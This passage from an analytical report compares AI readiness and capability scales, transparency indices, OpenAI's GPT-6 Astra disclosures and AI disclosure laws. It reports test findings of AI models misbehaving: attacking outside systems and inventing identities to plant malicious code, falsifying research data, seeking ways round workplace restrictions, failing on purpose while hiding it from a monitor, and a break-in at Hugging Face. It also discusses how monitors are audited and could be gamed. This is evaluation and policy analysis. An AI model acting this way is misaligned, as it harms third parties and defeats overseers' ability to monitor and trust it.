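| 0 | Theory | The research leader checks the ideas |
| 1 | Small experiments | Fellow researchers check the science |
| 2 | Tests on simulated or benchmark data | The team shows that its results are reproducible |
| 3 | Better-built software | Engineers join the review |
| 4 | Trials on real data | The review covers usefulness, privacy and security |
| 5 | A module for a larger application | The team and other stakeholders agree on product requirements |
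| 6 | Software fit for users | The review must cover legal compliance |
| 7 | Integration into existing systems | The review concentrates on data, tests and ethics |
| 8 | The final form, under expected conditions | All stakeholders have a representative |
| 9 | Use and monitoring | Owners repeat the review regularly |

Each project also has a "TRL Card" that records its data, results, assumptions and known limits, which gives readers much more information than the level alone. One card describes a level 4 tool that helps experts examine brain tissue. The tool classified the five main brain cancers with more than 97% accuracy, but according to the card, a different imaging source would require retraining the whole model. The card also states that a human expert must take part and that nobody has validated the tool for other diseases.

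Projects can also move down the levels. Any change to a component in use sends it back to level 7 or lower, so a team can't replace a model and keep the old rating.

Lavin and colleagues illustrate the framework with projects from medical imaging to particle physics. These examples show that teams can use it, but not that their products fail less often than other teams' products. The framework is also less useful to outsiders than GAO's guide. Most of the reviewers work on the project or have a stake in it. The full card stays on an internal website, so a company could follow every step without publishing anything.

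#### Has anyone used it since?

In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) combined Lavin and colleagues' framework with two other AI readiness scales. Their review of the field lists several more recent scales but doesn't name any companies that have adopted the framework, so the framework's influence on research is easier to document than its effect on products.

Vasquez and colleagues object that the framework relies on internal documents that outsiders rarely see. Their alternative uses a panel of language models to rate a project from a written description. One rates how realistic the tests were, and six others check for weaknesses, such as poor data or doubts about the legal right to use it. A serious weakness limits the project's level, and a final reviewer can lower the result but can't raise it above that limit.

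The panel treats missing information as neutral. This is reasonable for the graduate theses that Vasquez and colleagues tested it on, since a student may simply have left something out. But if companies used the same rule, a company that admitted doubts about its data could get a lower level than one that said nothing about them. A regulator would need to require answers to all six questions, or the rating would discourage disclosure.

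### Can a system be ready and harmful?

GAO states that readiness assessments don't measure risk, although they can identify problems for a separate risk assessment. A product can work reliably for years and still do great damage. Leaded petrol poisoned the air for decades, but it would have met the definition of level 9 throughout because it did what motorists wanted.

Vasquez and colleagues describe work by Browne and colleagues, who interviewed defence experts and proposed minimum standards for AI in alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. In their case studies, mature commercial systems at TRL 9 scored as low as level 1 under these standards.

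For a hospital that wants an agent to rebook appointments, readiness levels would still be better than OpenAI's five levels. To claim TRL 7, the developer would have to show that a prototype had rebooked appointments in a working hospital, and an independent team could check the records. The claim would apply only to that task and setting, so success at drafting emails wouldn't count.

But the hospital could still choose a dishonest agent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash could both plausibly reach TRL 9 for some everyday tasks, despite their very different cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. The levels would distinguish between them only if honesty were a requirement for the job. For instance, the hospital could allow no more than one unauthorised change per 1,000 bookings, and the agent would have to meet that limit before it reached level 8.

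## Do capability levels change what AI labs test and publish?

The US crash-reporting rules specify which driving automation levels they apply to, so the link between level and disclosure is explicit. No such rule ties OpenAI's five levels, or a claim of AGI, to any test or publication. Researchers therefore have to infer any effect of commercial levels on testing and publication from what AI companies do.

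### What would count as evidence?

Suppose a company introduces a level called "Agents", and over the next year the share of its published tests that involve agents rises from 10% to 40%. The level might have caused the rise, but so might better agents, which every company was building at the time. A researcher could count the same kind of test at similar companies without such a level and estimate the effect as

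(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the share at the company with the level, B is the share at the others, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If the share at the other companies rose from 10% to 35%, the estimate is 30 − 25 = 5 percentage points.

Comparing companies can show the effect of capability levels only if what they tested and published was following similar trends beforehand. OpenAI was already working on reasoning models when its leaders drew up the levels, so its research plans could have shaped both the levels and the tests. Internal records would be more convincing, such as a memo in which staff request a test because a level includes the ability, or a budget that moves money away from testing a property that no level includes.

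Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI can move company valuations and reorder public research priorities. This is a causal claim, but Aguilera Briones describes the paper's contribution as a framework rather than an empirical validation. Three recent surveys of AI companies' practices include measurements that a causal study would need, but none was designed to estimate the effect of a capability scale.

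### What the surveys measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the two averages aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 index scored four companies for the first time and set stricter criteria for several indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

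One indicator covers whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, but none covers commercial capability levels. Companies tended to publish evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

OpenAI introduced its levels in July 2024, between the last two editions of the index, which allows a crude version of the comparison. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. Among the other four companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and Meta 29, an average of 10.5. By the formula above, OpenAI did 3.5 points worse than its peers. Without Meta the gap would be almost 10 points, so the result depends mostly on Meta, which had its own reasons for becoming more secretive.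 Most of the indicators also cover matters, such as energy use, that a capability level would hardly affect.

The index is a better before-and-after case. In 2023 the researchers scored companies on what was already public, and in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports on the same 100 indicators. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. This supports the idea that a published list can shape disclosure, at least when someone asks about each item and publishes the scores. OpenAI's levels came with no such requests or scores. Not all of the index's gains lasted. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

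For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent panel grades nine companies in six areas twice a year. In the summer edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a four-point scale, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that these scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel also found that all three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Regular grades would help a causal study by showing changes over time, but a panel that reads a company's safety policy may lower its grade for changing a threshold even if its tests stay the same.

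The third survey, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), tracks how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models after release. Its two authors reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for practices such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They warn that companies increasingly share such information privately. A researcher who counted only public documents could therefore mistake a move to private reporting for a loss of interest.

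### What happened when persuasion lost its level?

A change in OpenAI's safety policy comes closer to the ideal test than anything in these surveys. On 15 April 2025, the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Its system card for GPT-4.5, published that February, had reported persuasion tests and a persuasion rating for the model. The system card for its next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, came out the day after the change, and its preparedness section covered only the three dangers that still had levels.

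OpenAI dropped persuasion from both its scale and its published results, but the first change may not have caused the second. The company had decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which could explain both changes. It may also have kept testing persuasion without publishing the results. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months later, which makes it possible to check the reverse case. If thresholds drive disclosure, manipulation results should have become more common in its model documentation after that, but not at companies without such a threshold.

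### What did OpenAI publish about GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released two main documents about Astra on 3 September 2026, an announcement for the public and a much longer system card. The results tables in the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, have 40 rows:

| Type of measure | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 34 | FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 97.6%; ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles), 99.9%; ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws), 100% |
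| Propensity | 5 | Attacks on systems outside the task, 0%; misleading claims about its own abilities, 4.2% |
| Safeguard | 1 | Harmful side effects in computer tasks when a second model reviews risky actions, 1.8% |

About 85% of the published results concern what Astra can do. Sorting the results takes some judgment. A test of medical answers, for example, covers safety as well as skill, but moving that test to another row would barely change the proportions.

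The tables give a score for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 38 of the 40 rows, and Astra does better in all 38. OpenAI also admitted in the announcement that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but did so near the end, without a figure. The tables do include an unflattering comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while Astra scored 57.2%.

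OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a very different balance. It reports dozens of capability tests, but also has long sections on alignment, resistance to attack and monitoring. These are some of the results:

| Type of measure | Test | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research | 78% |
| Capability | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 56%, against an expert average of 22% |
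| Propensity | Look for a way round a warning or a locked door in workplace software | 19% of runs, down from 64% |
| Propensity | Falsify data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs |
| Safeguard | Resist hidden instructions over 15 attempts | Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% |
| Safeguard | Catch Astra failing on purpose after testers told it to hide this | A monitor reading its reasoning caught under 11% of cases |

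The last test doesn't fit neatly into one category, because it measures both the monitor and Astra's ability to control what it writes down.

OpenAI's announcement gave a more favorable picture of Astra's restraint than the system card did. Both reported that Astra scored 0% on OpenAI's own test of whether it attacks systems outside its task. The system card also included a result from AISI, which put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), in some cases inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI was unsure how much weight to give these figures because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated.

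Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere. It also removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded. It recorded both changes in a dated log. Logs like this would help anyone studying whether disclosures change after a scale is changed.

#### What can one launch show?

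The Astra launch counts against the strongest version of the worry about commercial scales, that labs won't test whatever a scale leaves out. OpenAI published a great deal about deception and monitoring, though its levels mention neither. But by September 2026 OpenAI had largely stopped talking about the levels, and the announcement didn't place Astra on them, so the launch is weak evidence about what a company tests and publishes while it is promoting a scale.

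The announcement's headings may still reflect the levels. "Computer use" resembles level 3 and "Advancing scientific discovery" resembles level 4. But customers also pay for these capabilities, so the headings may reflect demand instead. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison with earlier launches and other companies' launches.

The link between tests and safety thresholds is much easier to document. OpenAI groups the biology results in the card under "High" and "Critical", and explains which obstacle to making a weapon each test represents. With Astra, it introduced three new biology tests for the Critical level. It also retired two hacking tests for the High level, because models had become too good at them for the results to be informative. The thresholds helped determine which tests would be useful, though concern about the danger presumably came before both the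 thresholds and the tests.

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI created its own test of whether Astra attacks systems outside its task. The company says the break-in was the reason for the test. There is no evidence this strong that any commercial level has led a lab to create a test.

### Why else might capability dominate?

Capability is easier to score than alignment. A maths problem has a right answer, and companies can run the same public benchmark on each other's models. In the Astra announcement, 26 of the 34 capability rows include a score for at least one rival's model, compared with one of the six alignment rows. OpenAI devised or adapted all six alignment tests.

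Measuring a rare propensity can also take a very large number of trials. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks with simulated tools to estimate how often Astra would misbehave as a coding assistant for its own staff, and an AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them. At that rate, a test with 500 tasks would have about a 27% chance of finding at least one case. The estimate also depends on the simulation being realistic and the monitor being accurate. Apollo Research, which ran the data-falsification test, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

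Capability scores also have problems. OpenAI warns in the card that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw that it recalled. On a newer set of flaws, it scored 39.0%. The announcement gives Sol's score on the same set as 5.5%, but OpenAI says in a footnote that this was partly due to a limit on the number of steps, and that Sol scored 11.5% with fewer limits. Even so, "39% of attacks succeeded" is easier to interpret than a count of attacks on the wrong target, because readers don't first have to decide what counts as one.

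Customers are another plausible reason. The announcement quotes companies that sell coding, legal and video tools, which mostly praise Astra's speed and the quality of its work. But customers can also want evidence about behaviour. OpenAI tells them they can delegate tasks to Astra with greater confidence, and cites its alignment results as support. Wan and colleagues found that the three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand more documentation, or these companies may have fewer secrets to protect.

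If either explanation is right, companies without a capability scale would also fill their announcements with capability results. A researcher could check this by sorting the launch tables of several companies in the same way.

### What does the law require?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

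| | SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Which companies? | Any developer of such a model, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories that provide such a model |
| Which dangers? | Help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an AI without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus others the company identifies |
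| What must be public? | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| What goes to officials? | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | The full framework and model report, and serious incidents |

The rules cover models above set computing thresholds and require companies to assess them for specific dangers, regardless of the commercial level a company assigns them. OpenAI could call a model an innovator, or AGI, without adding to its duties under SB 53 or the code.

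The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold but below California's. It could still be better at designing viruses than a less efficient model trained with four times as many operations, which would be above both thresholds. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as having systemic risk.

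SB 53 gives some legal force to the levels in safety policies. A large developer must explain in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and then follow the framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company still chooses the thresholds, so it can loosen them as long as it does so publicly. The EU code asks signatories to define risk tiers by capabilities and lets them add propensities. It also lists propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, among the possible sources of risk they should consider.

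These rules could explain much of the risk testing in Astra's system card. They can't explain the mathematics scores, which neither rule requires. They also can't explain why OpenAI started publishing system cards, since it released one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before either rule took effect. The law may matter more from now on by making it harder to stop publishing them. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

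### What else could companies publish?

Several proposals would have companies report how they use AI as well as what it can do. Anthropic has suggested three measures, covering AI's share of AI research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

Companies already publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses internal data to show that AI is speeding up the company's work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* took its headline from one such figure. A share of code is easy to inflate. If Claude writes 8,000 of 10,000 lines, its share is 80%. If staff then ask it for another 10,000 lines of routine tests, its share rises to 90%, although people are doing as much of the research as before.

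Comparing results would be more informative. In one demonstration, nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But Anthropic chose the problem, and agents do best where a computer can score each attempt. An outside evaluator could pick the problems at random from the company's list of current projects. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, would be an obvious choice if the company gave it access.

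The oversight of agents is harder to reduce to a number. A company could report that people or monitoring systems review 95% of what its agents do, even if the reviewers approve everything. Auditors could instead plant 100 harmful actions in the agents' work and count how many the company catches. METR has run similar tests on the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. A company could still tune its monitors to the tricks auditors use most, so the auditors would need to keep inventing new ones.

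For computing power, the simplest figure would be the share that goes to safety research. Auditors could check the total against bills from cloud providers, but they would have more trouble checking what a company labels as safety research. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents makes training and testing safer, but it also lets the company keep developing a more capable model. A company could choose whether to count such monitoring as safety research, and one that wanted a better figure would count it. The Transparency Index already covers how companies divide computing power among their teams, and computing is one of the subjects on which they disclose least.

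METR has also proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. In a separate comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR recommended measuring how far leading developers have automated their research and how much they rely on AI. It also suggested that the government prepare to require reports on training runs and deployments above a certain scale, which officials could compare with data centre records. A developer might keep a run just under the limit, or move work to a later stage of training that the rule doesn't count. SB 53 addresses the second possibility by including later fine-tuning in its total.

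METR's current work depends on companies agreeing to take part and on what they let it publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed. Government involvement would address this weakness.

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities on nine five-level scales, including language, problem solving, social interaction and handling physical objects. Experts rated the leading systems of the time at level 2 or 3 on each scale. The OECD doesn't sell AI, so it has less reason than a company to overrate a particular model. Its nine separate ratings also show differences between abilities that OpenAI's single scale would hide.

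The OECD's experts still have to rely on the available benchmarks, and companies can train their models to do well on those. The indicators are also meant to help governments plan for changes in education and work, so they describe abilities and leave out most propensities. Two agents with the same nine ratings could differ greatly in how often they cheat.
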